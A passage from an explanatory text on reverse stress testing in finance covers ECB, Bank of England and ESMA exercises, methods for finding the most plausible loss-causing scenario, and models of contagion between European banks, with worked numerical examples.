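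Other plans can also interfere with each other. A bank that stops lending protects itself, but if half of the banks stop, companies that need to refinance may default, and every bank's loan losses rise. Investors may be reluctant to buy new bank shares while most banks are suspending dividends. The ECB pointed out that such actions may be less effective when many banks take them together, and that some banks were too optimistic about carrying them out in a general crisis.

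The percentages count banks, not the value of what the banks would sell, so they don't measure how much damage simultaneous sales would do. Sales by 44 small banks could do less damage than sales by four large ones. The banks also planned for different scenarios. One would sell in a crisis over Taiwan and another in an energy shortage in Europe, so their sales would coincide only if a single event hit both banks. Estimating the damage requires a network model, which the bank-by-bank exercise did not include.

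### What the result could change

The test could affect a bank's capital requirements only indirectly. The ECB sets each bank a *Pillar 2 requirement*, a binding capital requirement on top of the common minimum. If the test revealed poor modelling or planning, the ECB could take that into account when assessing how well the bank is run, and this could change the requirement. The ECB ruled out any effect on *Pillar 2 guidance*, which is further capital that it expects a bank to hold but does not require.

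This limit makes sense because the ECB required every bank to model a loss of at least 300 basis points, so the size of the loss can't show which bank needs more capital. The quality of the analysis is more informative, and the ECB emphasized in its press release the banks' ability to work out how geopolitical risks could affect their business. But a bank can write a careful report about a scenario that suits it. The ECB plans to address individual weaknesses in its regular discussions with the banks.

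### Testing clearing houses

A clearing house, or *central counterparty*, stands between the buyer and the seller of a trade and guarantees it to both. If one of its members defaults, the clearing house takes over that member's positions and has to pay any losses on them until it can sell or hedge them. It draws on several pots of money in a fixed order:

1. collateral and other contributions from the member that defaulted;
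2. a slice of the clearing house's own capital;
3. the other members' contributions to a shared *default fund*;
4. extra money that it can demand from the surviving members.

If all four run out, the clearing house may have to withhold part of the gains it owes members, or cancel contracts. The fixed order gives a supervisor a ready-made set of failure thresholds. Clearing houses also have detailed records of their members' positions, so exposures are much better known than in most banking tests.

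The Bank of England's *2025 CCP Stress Test* (2025) began with a forward test of the three British clearing houses. The baseline scenario included falls of 16 percent in the FTSE 100 share index, 17 percent in the oil price and 10 percent in the copper price, each over two days. The Bank assumed that each clearing service also faced the default of the two members whose failure would do the most damage, since clearing houses have to hold enough money to survive two such defaults. No service used up its default fund. ICE Clear Europe's futures and options service was the worst affected, using 19 percent of the members' shared money.

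The Bank then made three assumptions more severe, separately and in combination. It multiplied the price moves by 1.5 and by 2, raised the number of defaulting members to as many as five, and made the defaulters' positions harder to sell. It had first assumed that a clearing house could sell a quarter of a normal day's trading volume each day without moving the price, and it cut this to as little as 5 percent. At 5 percent, a position equal to two days' normal trading takes 40 days to sell instead of eight, and prices can keep moving during that time. "Selling costs" in the table are the extra losses from this delay.

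| Clearing service | What it took to exhaust the default fund | Extra money from surviving members |
|---|---|---|
| ICE Clear Europe, futures and options | Price moves of 1.5 times the baseline, or baseline moves with at least three defaults and selling costs | Ran out in some combinations; at twice the baseline, this took more than two defaults or harsher selling costs |
| LME Clear, metals | More than two defaults at 1.5 times the baseline, if selling costs are left out | Ran out in some combinations; at twice the baseline, this took more than two defaults |
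| LCH SwapClear, interest rate swaps | At 1.5 times the baseline, more than two defaults and selling costs | Never ran out |
| LCH RepoClear, loans against British government bonds | More than two defaults or selling costs, even at twice the baseline | Partly used in some combinations |
| LCH ForexClear, currencies | Happened only in some of the harsher combinations | Partly used in some combinations |
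| LCH EquityClear, shares | No combination used any of the fund | Never needed |

The entries for LME Clear and RepoClear are lower bounds because the Bank didn't report exactly what would exhaust either fund. It reported that LME Clear's fund withstood two defaults at 1.5 times the baseline, excluding selling costs, and that RepoClear's withstood two at twice the baseline. The Bank concedes that the exercise is "not strictly a reverse stress test" because it doesn't find precise breaking points. If a fund survives the baseline and fails at 1.5 times that level, its breaking point lies between the two, which is precise enough for many purposes.

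Only the ICE and LME services used up all four pots of money in any of the combinations tested. In the Bank of England's earlier *2023 CCP Supervisory Stress Test*, only the LME service did. This doesn't show that ICE has become weaker, because the scenarios were different and clearing houses held unusually large amounts of collateral in 2023 after the turbulent markets of 2022.

A more serious limitation is that multiplying a scenario makes its price moves larger without changing their direction. When the Bank reversed the baseline, so that prices that had fallen now rose, losses beyond the defaulting members' own money increased at every service except EquityClear and more than doubled at SwapClear. Losses rose partly because some reversed moves, such as the rise in oil prices, were larger than any in the historical record. Still, a clearing house that can survive twice the baseline may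 be much less able to withstand a different set of price moves.

The Bank also searched more widely by fitting a statistical model to past movements in more than 800 prices and rates, including their tendency to move together in a crisis, and drawing 50,000 scenarios from it. It kept about 1,000 that were severe and not too similar to each other, and estimated the losses if two members defaulted. Fewer than ten of these scenarios exhausted the money that any clearing house had collected in advance, and all of those included price moves beyond the historical worst. This comes closer to a true reverse test, since the Bank could examine what the failures had in common. The count isn't a probability of failure, because the Bank deliberately selected extreme scenarios and removed similar ones. The Bank also used a simplified model of how members' positions gain and lose value.

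The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the equivalent test for the European Union, assumed that the same members defaulted at every clearing house at once. At the baseline price moves, ESMA (2024) found no shortfall in the money collected in advance, even with five defaults and doubled selling costs. With two defaults and selling costs included, a shortfall first appeared when price moves reached 1.5 times the baseline. With more defaults, a shortfall appeared at 1.2 times the baseline. Like the Bank, ESMA found that larger price moves did more damage than extra defaults or higher selling costs.

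To find dangerous price moves, ESMA takes at least four prices to which a clearing house is heavily exposed and considers every combination of those prices rising, falling or staying the same. Four prices give 81 combinations. ESMA keeps the most damaging ones, searches the historical record for the days that most resemble them, and uses the actual price moves on those days as the scenario.

Neither supervisor's test covers everything that could break a clearing house. ESMA left out operational failures, member defaults caused by losses elsewhere, and the further price falls that defaults might cause. These omissions make the clearing houses look safer. The Bank plans its next public test for 2027. ESMA (2026) launched an exercise in April 2026 that covers 16 clearing houses and includes a reverse test to identify "potential breaking points". Its results are due in early 2027.

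### Asking firms how they would react

The Bank of England uses a different exercise to study how many firms act at once. The first began in June 2023 and examined how banks and other financial firms would behave when markets came under stress, according to the Bank's *System-wide exploratory scenario*. The Bank gave the firms a hypothetical scenario and asked how it would affect their business and how they would respond. It then ran a second round that accounted for the behaviour it had observed in the first. According to JD Supra's *Bank of England System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Exercise*, the Bank judged this an effective way to understand system-wide weaknesses and decided to invest in its own models of them.

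The second exercise concerns private markets, where investment funds buy companies or lend to them outside the public stock and bond markets. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) describes a severe global recession lasting five years. Supply chains break down, energy prices and interest rates rise, and the main British share index falls by about 30 percent in the first year. The 46 participants, who all volunteered, include banks, insurers, pension funds and the managers of private funds.

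This is a forward test, because the Bank of England fixes the recession and then finds out what follows. Each firm works out its losses and decides how it would respond, for example whether it would go on lending. The Bank then adds up the answers and discusses them with the firms, which can change their plans once they know what the others intend. A fund that had counted on selling its loans might learn that most of the likely buyers were planning to sell too.

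The ECB's test had no such round. The ECB would first have had to give all its banks the same crisis to add one, because each was responding to a different crisis. The Bank's method also has weaknesses. Firms may not do in a crisis what they said they would do in an exercise, and one chance to revise their plans may not be enough for their reactions to settle.

To turn this into a reverse test, the Bank of England would have to fix an outcome, such as British companies losing a certain share of their credit, and vary the recession until the firms' combined reactions produced it. That could take hundreds of rounds. The first exercise took a year from the start of round one to the final report. The second began in December 2025, and the Bank expects to publish its final report in early 2027.

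## Finding the most plausible shock behind a given loss

A bank that runs a reverse stress test by trial and error can stop at the first scenario that does enough damage, even if equally damaging ones are far more likely. McNeil's *Scenario Sets, Risk Measures and Stress Testing Part 1* notes that regulators suggest "extreme but plausible" scenarios but give no clear guidance on choosing them. Statisticians have an explicit rule for choosing, but it requires a probability model of the shocks, which many users of reverse tests hoped to avoid.

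### The most likely scenario that reaches the threshold

Take a fund that loses money when share prices fall and when interest rates rise. Let $x_1$ be the fall in share prices and $x_2$ the rise in rates, both in standard deviations, a standard measure of how much something varies. The fund loses £1 million for each standard deviation that shares fall and £2 million for each one that rates rise. In millions of pounds, its loss is

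$$L = w'x = x_1 + 2x_2, \qquad w = (1, 2)$$

where $w$ lists the exposures and $w'x$ means multiplying each exposure by its shock and adding up. Suppose the fund fails at a loss of £7.94 million. It gets there if rates rise by 3.97 standard deviations and shares stay put, if shares fall by 7.94 and rates stay put, if both move by 2.65, or in countless other ways.

The usual rule is to choose the scenario with the highest probability density among those that reach the failure threshold $L^*$:

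$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(x) \ge L^*$$

Any exact pair of values has zero probability, so the rule compares densities, meaning the probability within a small area around each scenario. *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood* (Glasserman, Kang and Kang, 2013) defines reverse stress testing this way. Engineers use the same idea to find the most likely way for a structure to fail, which they call the "design point".

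The simplest case has an exact answer. Assume that the shocks follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $S$, a table showing how much each factor varies and how they vary together. The density is then

$$f(x) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\, x'S^{-1}x\right)$$

The square root of $x'S^{-1}x$ is the *Mahalanobis distance*. It measures how unusual a combination of shocks is, given how the factors normally move together. The most likely failing scenario is the one with the smallest distance, and it loses exactly $L^*$, because shrinking a more damaging scenario slightly would make it likelier and still cause failure. To find it, minimise

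$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,x'S^{-1}x - \lambda\,(w'x - L^*)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $x = \lambda S w$. Putting this into $w'x = L^*$ gives $\lambda = L^*/(w'Sw)$, so

$$x^* = \frac{L^*}{w'Sw}\, S w$$

Here $w'Sw$ is the variance of the loss. If the two shocks have a correlation of 0.5, then $Sw = (2, 2.5)$ and the variance is $2 + 2 \times 2.5 = 7$. The standard deviation is about 2.65, so £7.94 million is a three-standard-deviation loss. The most likely way to lose that much is for shares to fall by 2.27 standard deviations and rates to rise by 2.83.

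The density at this scenario is about 400 times as high as at the one where only rates move. But the scenario in which both move by 2.65 is nearly as plausible, at 85 percent of the maximum density.

The correlation affects both the scenario and the chance of failure:

| Correlation | Fall in shares | Rise in rates | Chance of losing at least £7.94 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.58 | 2.68 | 1 in 290 |
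| 0.5 | 2.27 | 2.83 | 1 in 740 |
| 0 | 1.59 | 3.17 | 1 in 5,200 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 3.97 | 1 in 440,000 |

In the last row, shares don't move, even though the fund would lose money if they fell. With a negative correlation, shares would normally go up when rates rise so sharply, and the fund's exposure to a fall in shares only offsets that gain. The correlation affects the chance of failure much more than it affects the scenario. Lowering it from 0.9 to zero changes the rise in rates by less than a fifth but makes failure 18 times less likely.

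### The worst loss among plausible scenarios

Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, fix the plausibility instead of the loss. They define a region of plausible scenarios and search it for the one with the worst loss. If the region contains everything within a Mahalanobis distance $k$, the worst loss in the simple case is

$$k\sqrt{w'Sw}$$

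For the fund, $k = 3$ gives a loss of £7.94 million and the same scenario as before, so the two methods agree. They can differ for a very safe bank. A reverse test will still find a scenario in which the bank fails, however implausible the shock, while a search of the plausible region may find no failure at all. That second result is less reassuring than it sounds because it depends on where the analyst drew the boundary. For the fund, moving the boundary to $k = 4$ raises the worst loss to £10.6 million.

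Adding factors can also change the worst loss even when they have no effect on the fund. Suppose the analyst makes the region just large enough to hold 99 percent of the probability. With two factors, the fund's worst loss is £8.0 million. If the analyst adds eight factors to which the fund has no exposure, the region has to grow to hold 99 percent, and the worst loss rises to £12.7 million. Breuer and colleagues propose a measure of plausibility that avoids this problem, and keeping $k$ fixed would solve it here.

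McNeil and Smith (2012), in *Multivariate stress scenarios and solvency*, draw the boundary differently, excluding any scenario that a straight cut can place on a side with very little total probability. They call the worst remaining scenario for an insurer the "least solvent likely event". If the cut-off for that probability is 0.135 percent, the fund's boundary is again at a distance of three, however many factors the analyst adds.

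These definitions agree only if the distribution is *elliptical*, meaning that scenarios of equal density form ellipses, as they do for the normal distribution. *On the computation of multivariate scenario sets* (Giorgi and McNeil, 2016) notes that sets based on cuts generally differ from those based on density when the distribution is skewed. Many market risks are skewed, so two analysts with the same data and model can disagree about which scenarios are plausible if they use different definitions.

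### Fat tails

Extreme market moves are much more common than a normal distribution implies. Analysts often instead use a Student-t distribution, whose tails get fatter as its *degrees of freedom*, $\nu$, decrease. According to Glasserman and colleagues, values of $\nu$ from 5 to 7 often fit market data well.

Fat tails don't change which scenario is most likely, as long as $S$ is known and the distribution is elliptical. Hurlin and colleagues show this for the Student-t, whose density also falls as the Mahalanobis distance grows, so the closest failing scenario is still the most likely. Fat tails do change the scenario's plausibility, which Hurlin and colleagues score as the probability of a shock at least as far from normal conditions. By their formulas, the fund's scenario scores 1.1 percent under a normal distribution and 2.9 percent under a Student-t with $\nu = 6$ and the same covariances.

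This score counts shocks in every direction, including those that make the fund money, so a board could easily mistake it for the chance of failure, which is much lower. Under the normal distribution, the chance of losing £7.94 million is only 0.135 percent. The score also rises with the number of factors. A scenario with ten factors at the same distance would score 53 percent, so comparing scores between models with different numbers of factors is misleading.

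When nobody knows $S$, fat tails matter for the scenario too. Glasserman and colleagues estimate the scenario directly from past data. They keep only the days on which the loss reached the threshold and average the shocks on those days. This average is too severe, because some of the days were much worse than the threshold, so they scale it down. For a Student-t distribution and a high threshold, the factor is

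$$\frac{\nu - 1}{\nu}$$

or 0.80 to 0.86 for typical market data. For a normal distribution the factor approaches one as the threshold rises, though at three standard deviations the average is still about 9 percent too severe.

### Too few bad days

Averaging bad days works only if there are enough of them. In 3,000 days of data, about 12 years of trading, there are about 30 one-in-a-hundred losses and probably none big enough to break a bank. Glasserman and colleagues suggest extrapolating from lower thresholds or using simulated data. Informa Connect's *Quantitative reverse stress testing, bottom up* describes a method that relies entirely on simulation. It generates many possible futures for a bank and picks out those that add most to the bank's cost of capital. Simulation can produce any number of bad days, but how realistic they are depends on the model.

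Zhou and Nolde (2024), in *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas*, fit a model to all days, good and bad, and extrapolate from it. A *copula* describes how variables move together, separately from how each behaves on its own. A *vine* copula builds that description from pairs of variables, so one pair can be closely linked in a crisis while another is hardly linked.

They compared their method with that of Glasserman and colleagues on simulated data, for which they could calculate the right answer. In one test, they drew 500 samples of 3,000 days from a Student-t distribution with two factors, which satisfies every assumption of the older method. The typical error of their best version was 1.7 percent for one factor and 4.6 percent for the other, compared with 7.6 and 13.4 percent for the older method. A second test imitated a real portfolio of four currencies.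 For the Canadian dollar, which caused most of the losses, the error was 0.1 percent with their method and 7.9 percent with the older one. For the Australian dollar, the errors were 11 and 55 percent, respectively.

These results probably make the vine copula look better than it would on a real portfolio, because the data in both tests came from distributions that it can reproduce. Real returns may not follow such a distribution. Zhou and Nolde also applied the methods to three portfolios from a bank, with about 3,000 days of data from 2008 to 2020, but they acknowledge that nobody can check the accuracy of a scenario estimated from real data. For the four-currency portfolio, the two methods gave similar answers at a one-in-a-hundred loss but diverged at a one-in-a-thousand loss, which only about three days in the data had reached.

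Even an unbiased method will often produce a scenario that falls short of the loss threshold. In the two-factor test, about half of the estimated scenarios produced losses slightly below it. A cruder version of the copula method overshot the threshold by about 2 percent on average and reached it in 95 percent of the samples. A risk manager who needs a scenario that causes failure may prefer the cruder version.

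### Losses with more than one likely cause

The formula for $x^*$ assumes that twice the shock causes twice the loss. This assumption fails for a fund that has sold certain options, because the fund can lose money whichever way interest rates move. It may therefore have two equally likely failure scenarios in opposite directions. The assumption also fails when there is contagion between institutions, because small shocks may do little damage until one of them sets off a chain of failures.

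One of the portfolios studied by Zhou and Nolde held five currencies, and its large losses came sometimes with big rises in the Canadian and Australian dollars and sometimes with big falls. The rarer pattern occurred mostly between December 2015 and February 2016 and between March and June 2020. Zhou and Nolde associate it with economic downturns, though a change in the bank's own positions could also explain it. The method of Glasserman and colleagues averaged the two patterns, so the rises and falls partly cancelled out and the resulting scenario didn't reach the loss threshold. The copula method captured only the more common pattern. Zhou and Nolde solve this by splitting the data and finding a scenario for each pattern.

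Glasserman and colleagues warn against relying on a single scenario, even the most likely one. Hurlin and colleagues keep every failing scenario whose density is at least a chosen fraction of the highest. If that fraction is 61 percent, the fund's scenarios with a loss of exactly £7.94 million range from a fall in shares of 1.61 standard deviations with a rise in rates of 3.16 to a fall of 2.92 with a rise of 2.51. The fund can therefore be fairly confident about the size of the rise in rates, but much less confident about the fall in shares. To get a list short enough for a board to discuss, Hurlin and colleagues start with the most likely scenario and repeatedly add the candidate that differs most from those already chosen, typically stopping at 5 to 12 scenarios.

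### Completing a scenario from one shock

Sometimes an analyst knows one part of the scenario, such as a crash in share prices, and needs to fill in the rest. Breuer and colleagues show that the most plausible scenario sets every other factor to its expected value given the known shock. In the fund's case, share falls and rate rises have a correlation of 0.5, so if shares fall by three standard deviations, rates should rise by 1.5 standard deviations. Leaving rates unchanged, as a simple stress test might, makes the scenario between four and five times less likely.

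*Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (Sparviero and Viola, 2025) builds on the same idea. Despite the paper's title, its method starts from a shock to one market rather than from a loss, so it is closer to a forward test that fills in the rest of the scenario. Sparviero and Viola tried it on five years of data for five market indices, with 1,000 simulations. In one experiment, European government bonds lost 11 percent over 58 trading days, a shock modelled on August to October 2022. In the median simulation, European shares rose by 12 percent and American shares by 11 percent.

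Sparviero and Viola regard this as coherent because it matches the historical correlation in their data. But share prices fell during those months in both Europe and the United States. One reason for the mismatch may be that the method, by default, turns the shock into equal daily moves, here a fall of about 0.2 percent a day, and then uses how other markets behaved on days like that. Those are ordinary days, which may have little to do with a bond market crash. Sparviero and Viola suggest using weekly or longer moves instead, which should help somewhat.

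They also compared versions of the method on a 30 percent fall in European shares. The version that only reuses past observations gave the narrowest range of outcomes, because it kept drawing the same few observations. Someone who didn't know this could mistake the narrow range for precision.

### Geopolitical shocks and company loans

Hurlin and colleagues apply the most-likely-scenario rule to the problem the ECB gave its banks. Their scenario combines economic variables with an index of geopolitical risk, such as one based on how often newspapers report on wars, terrorism and military tensions. These factors raise each borrower's chance of default through its *log-odds*, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default. Adding one to the log-odds raises a 2 percent chance of default to 5.3 percent, and adding two raises it to 13 percent. The model uses these chances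 of default to calculate the bank's capital ratio. A computer then searches for the most likely failing scenario from many different starting points, because a single search can get stuck on a scenario that is only the most likely among similar ones.

The model's main advance on earlier methods is that failure depends on a bank's capital ratio, not just its losses. Hurlin and colleagues haven't yet tested the model on a real bank, and they leave it to future work to estimate its sensitivities and compare its scenarios with past crises.

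The model's failure threshold also needs correcting. Hurlin and colleagues set it at 97 percent of the starting capital ratio and treat this as equivalent to the ECB's 300 basis points. For a bank that starts at 15 percent, the threshold is 14.55 percent, a fall of only 45 basis points. The model also uses a bad-case loss within each scenario, not the average loss. Failure therefore requires both the scenario and further bad luck, but the plausibility score covers only the scenario.

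### How much of the probability model remains

Kroell, Pesenti and Jaimungal (2023), in *Stressing Dynamic Loss Models*, depend even more on a probability distribution, which a sceptic could say defeats the point of a reverse stress test. They look for the smallest change to an entire probability model that would produce a given bad outcome, such as a higher bad-case loss for an insurer. The result describes how often claims would arrive and how large they would be, which is more informative than a single scenario, but it is only as reliable as the original model.

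The objection is right about the chance of failure, which varied enormously in the fund's table. But finding the most likely scenario requires knowing less about the distribution. If every variance and covariance doubles, the formula gives the same $x^*$ because the doubling cancels out. The thickness of the tails doesn't matter either if the distribution is elliptical. The analyst still has to assume that it is, and has to know the relative sizes of the shocks and their correlations. These assumptions are weaker than those a loss forecast needs, but they can still fail, since correlations often rise in a crisis.

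An analyst who is unsure of a correlation can try a range of values. In the fund's case, the rise in rates is larger than the fall in shares for every correlation below one, so the fund can start by reducing its exposure to interest rates even if nobody can agree on the correlation.

Hurlin and colleagues reduce the assumptions needed in another way, by fixing geopolitical risk at several levels and finding the most likely economic conditions that would make the bank fail at each one. The bank still needs a view of how the economy behaves when tensions are high, but it can learn whether it would survive a war in a mild recession without estimating how likely a war is.

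No method will remove all of the dispute. Density depends on the scale of measurement, so using percentage changes in prices instead of changes in their logarithms can give a slightly different scenario. More seriously, a model fitted to history assigns very little density to combinations that haven't happened before. The ECB's comparison of banks' assumptions with the historical record has the same weakness. If the fund had estimated its correlation from years when shares and interest rates tended to rise together, it might have used −0.5 and put its chance of failure at 1 in 440,000. In 2022 rates rose while shares fell. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance would have been 1 in 740, and a board that had dismissed the scenario as implausible would have been relying on a correlation that no longer held.

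## Finding the smallest shock that brings down a network

The fund in the last examples lost money directly from market moves. A bank in a network can also lose money because other banks have lost money, so the initial shock may be much smaller than the final loss. A reverse stress test of the whole network looks for the smallest outside shock that would grow into a chosen loss as it spreads between banks.

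Grigat and Caccioli (2017), in *Reverse stress testing interbank networks*, turned this search into an optimisation problem and solved it for 44 European banks. They found no earlier reverse stress tests of systemic risk in interbank networks.

### How losses spread in the model

The model tracks each bank's *equity*, another word for its capital. Let $h_i(t)$ be the share of its original equity that bank $i$ has lost by step $t$. Part of that loss, $u_i(t)$, comes from assets outside the network, such as mortgages. The rest comes from loans to other banks:

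$$h_i(t) = \beta \sum_j \Lambda_{ij}\, h_j(t-1) + u_i(t), \qquad \Lambda_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{E_i}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the amount that bank $i$ has lent to bank $j$, and $E_i$ is bank $i$'s original equity. Each entry of $\Lambda$ is therefore an exposure divided by the lender's original equity. If a bank with €4 billion of equity has lent €2 billion to another bank, the entry is 0.5.

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly a borrower's losses affect the value of its debts. If $\beta$ is one and the borrower has lost 10 percent of its equity, the loan loses 10 percent of its value, even if the borrower hasn't defaulted. The lender in the example then loses 5 percent of its own equity. Grigat and Caccioli took this rule from DebtRank, an existing model of how distress spreads between banks.

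When a loss passes repeatedly through the network with no further outside shock, each bank's share of it typically settles down after enough rounds. Each further round then multiplies every bank's loss by the same number, which is the largest *eigenvalue* of the matrix $\beta\Lambda$, or the *amplification* for short. The loss dies out if the amplification is below one and grows if it is above one. The amplification resembles the branching ratio, but it is based on lost equity instead of the number of failures.

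### The smallest shock in three steps

The failure threshold is a loss of at least $\ell_i$ of bank $i$'s equity by the last step, $T$, for every bank. Many sequences of outside shocks reach it, and Grigat and Caccioli choose the one with the smallest sum of squared changes:

$$\min \sum_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(u_i(t) - u_i(t-1)\big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_i(T) \ge \ell_i \text{ for every } i$$

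Squaring the changes penalises large jumps, so the solution tends to spread the shock over time and across banks. It is also the most likely solution under the density rule if the changes are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance at every bank. That is a strong assumption because a recession hits most banks at once.

The arithmetic is short if all banks are alike. Each bank then follows $h(t) = \lambda h(t-1) + u(t)$, where $\lambda$ is the amplification. Call the changes in the outside loss $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$. After three steps,

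$$h(3) = (1 + \lambda + \lambda^2)\, d_1 + (1 + \lambda)\, d_2 + d_3$$

The first change has the largest multiplier because it has had the most time to go round the network. The sum of squares is smallest when each change is proportional to its multiplier. Writing $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ for the multipliers and $\ell$ for the target gives

$$d_s = \frac{a_s\, \ell}{a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2}$$

With a target of 10 percent and an amplification of 0.5, the multipliers are 1.75, 1.5 and 1, and their squares add up to 6.3125. The first change is $1.75 \times 10 / 6.3125 = 2.77$ percent of equity, and the other two are 2.38 and 1.58 percent. With an amplification of 1.5, the multipliers are 4.75, 2.5 and 1, their squares add up to 29.8125, and the changes are 1.59, 0.84 and 0.34 percent.

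| Share of original equity lost | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification 0.5: outside loss so far | 2.8% | 5.1% | 6.7% |
| Amplification 0.5: total loss so far | 2.8% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Amplification 1.5: outside loss so far | 1.6% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Amplification 1.5: total loss so far | 1.6% | 4.8% | 10.0% |

With no amplification at all, the outside loss would have to be the full 10 percent.

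"Smallest" here means having the smallest sum of squares, not the smallest total. If the whole outside loss came in the first step, 5.7 percent would be enough to bring down the network at an amplification of 0.5, and 2.1 percent at 1.5. An analyst who expects a sudden shock should therefore minimise a measure other than the sum of squares.

The number of steps matters even more. Over 20 steps, the required outside loss falls only to 5.2 percent when the amplification is 0.5, but to 0.0025 percent when it is 1.5. For a bank with €50 billion of equity, that is about €1.25 million, an amount large banks often lose without causing a crisis. A model in which such a small shock can break the banking system is as suspect as one in which only an implausibly large shock can. This model produces that result because its banks never react, lenders recover nothing, and no authority steps in.

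### The 44 European banks

Grigat and Caccioli collected the 2015 equity of each bank in the STOXX Europe 600 Banks share index, along with its total lending to and borrowing from other banks that year. These totals don't show who lent to whom, so they estimated the individual loans with RAS, a standard procedure that spreads each bank's lending over all the others until every total matches.

Spreading the loans evenly can hide a dangerous exposure. Suppose two banks each lend €10 billion in total, and two others each borrow €10 billion. The totals are the same whether each lender lent everything to a different borrower or half to each. RAS would assume that each lender split its loans equally. A lender with €6 billion of equity would survive the complete loss of a €5 billion loan but not of a €10 billion one.

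In the resulting network, the amplification was 1.38 with $\beta$ equal to one. Grigat and Caccioli varied $\beta$ to see what would happen at other levels. As the amplification rose, the shocks needed to reach the target became smaller and fell on fewer banks. They measured the concentration with

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is bank $i$'s share of the total squared shock. The result is 44 if all the banks share the shock equally and 1 if a single bank takes all of it. At low amplification, the shock was spread more or less evenly. At an amplification of 1.5, shocking only the five banks with the largest shares produced about 70 percent of the losses that came from shocking all 44. Randomly chosen banks showed no such concentration.

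The shock becomes concentrated because the banks differ. In a supplement, Grigat and Caccioli report that the average bank had lent other banks 0.8 times its equity, but the figure ranged from 0.017 to 6.2. In a network of identical banks, the shock would stay evenly spread no matter how high the amplification was.

### Ranking the banks and moving capital

The shares $p_i$ also give a fairly stable ranking of the banks. When Grigat and Caccioli randomly changed each bank's equity by up to 10 percent in 100 trials, banks moved by 0.8 places on average and six at most. Ten of the 15 European banks that regulators classed as globally important in 2015 were among the top 15, while about five would be expected in a random ranking.

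The meaning of the ranking is less clear. Take three banks over two steps, with $\beta$ equal to one. Bank P has lent bank Q an amount equal to P's whole equity, while bank R neither lends nor borrows. If each has to lose 10 percent, the smallest shock puts 47 percent of the squared total on Q, 45 percent on R and 7 percent on P. R ranks almost level with Q, even though it can't harm another bank, because R's whole loss has to come from the direct shock. A target for the combined loss of the three banks would avoid this, since a shock to Q would count toward both Q's loss and P's.

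Unlike R, all 44 real banks were connected, and the test with the five top banks confirms that those banks spread losses when amplification is high. But a supervisor should run such a test before treating a bank's high rank as a sign that it endangers other banks.

Grigat and Caccioli then used the ranking to distribute capital. They added 5 percent to the system's total equity, either by raising every bank's equity by 5 percent or by giving each bank a part proportional to its share of the shock. When the amplification was above one, the targeted method reduced losses much more. When it was below one, the two methods did about equally well. Extra capital had sharply diminishing returns. Going from 1 to 2 percent helped far more than going from 4 to 5 percent.

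The case for targeting therefore depends on $\beta$. The amplification is 1.38 times $\beta$, so it exceeds one only if $\beta$ is above about 0.72, meaning a lender loses at least 72 percent of a loan when the borrower's equity is gone. Five banks caused most of the damage at an amplification of 1.5, but that requires a $\beta$ above one, so it describes a hypothetical system with more lending relative to equity than these banks had.

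The experiment also favours the targeted policy because it measured losses under the same shock that had produced the ranking. Moving capital changes the weakest points of the network, as cutting C's loan to B did in the three-firm example, so a full comparison would repeat the search for each policy.

### Three simplifications

In this model, doubling the outside shock doubles every bank's loss, and the model as written lets a bank lose more than 100 percent of its equity. Grigat and Caccioli think DebtRank probably overestimates losses compared with other models of interbank lending. If so, the shocks they find are lower bounds on the shock needed to do the same damage. The bound applies only to losses spread through interbank lending, because with forced asset sales, which the model leaves out, a smaller shock could be enough.

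The complete network is another simplification, since most real banks lend to only some of the others. Grigat and Caccioli repeated the analysis on 100 networks with 60 percent of the possible links, and the shocks again became smaller and more concentrated as amplification rose. This supports the general pattern, but it is weaker support for any one bank's place in the ranking, because all the networks came from the same totals and a real network may have far fewer links.

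Finally, the banks are passive and don't call in loans, cut lending or sell assets as trouble spreads. Letting them do so makes the search harder but more realistic. Michel Baes and Eric Schaanning did this for asset sales.

### When banks have to sell

Two banks that have never dealt with each other can still harm each other if they hold the same bonds. When one sells, the price falls and the other's holdings lose value. Cont and Schaanning call this price-mediated contagion.

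Leverage makes these sales large. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of assets and €5 billion of capital, the minimum allowed for those assets. If it loses €1 billion on loans it can't sell, its remaining €4 billion of capital supports only €80 billion of assets, so it has to sell €19 billion of bonds. If it has to sell them 1 percent below the market price, the loss on the sale reduces its capital further and it must sell €23.75 billion, even ignoring the lower value of the bonds it keeps.

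*Reverse stress testing: Scenario design for macroprudential stress tests* (Baes and Schaanning, 2023) assumes that each bank responds to a shock in its own best interest, and presents an algorithm that looks for the shocks that cause the most contagion despite those responses. Baes and Schaanning applied the algorithm to the banks' holdings in the EBA's 2016 stress test and sorted the resulting 10,000 worst-case scenarios into 12 families, each concentrated in one part of Europe. The scenarios within a family varied widely but tended to hurt the same banks. They conclude that the exact scenario matters less than putting enough stress on the most vulnerable banks.

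Different shocks lead to much the same list of banks, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a ranking instead of a forecast. However, the scenarios were all chosen for one kind of damage, so the list may be of little help in finding banks that are vulnerable in other ways. In a 2019 draft, the banks that lost most from the initial shock were different from those that lost most from forced sales.

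Klaus Düllmann, who discussed that draft at an EBA workshop, questioned how it selected the worst cases. The draft evaluated 22,500 scenarios and kept the 400 in which forced sales cost more than €40 billion, a cut-off that determined the results and needed a better justification. He also pointed out that shocks that move together as they did in the past aren't necessarily plausible. Capping the initial loss, as the draft did, keeps the scenarios from being absurdly severe but doesn't show which of those left are more likely.

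### Searching thousands of possible economies

An analyst can also simulate many futures and pick out the bad ones, instead of using optimisation. *Stress testing with multiple scenarios* (Aikman, Angotti and Budnik, 2024) does this with an ECB model of 19 euro-area economies and about 90 banks, which make up around 70 percent of the area's banking sector. Each run draws economic shocks from the historical record and varies the model's estimated parameters, because those are uncertain too.

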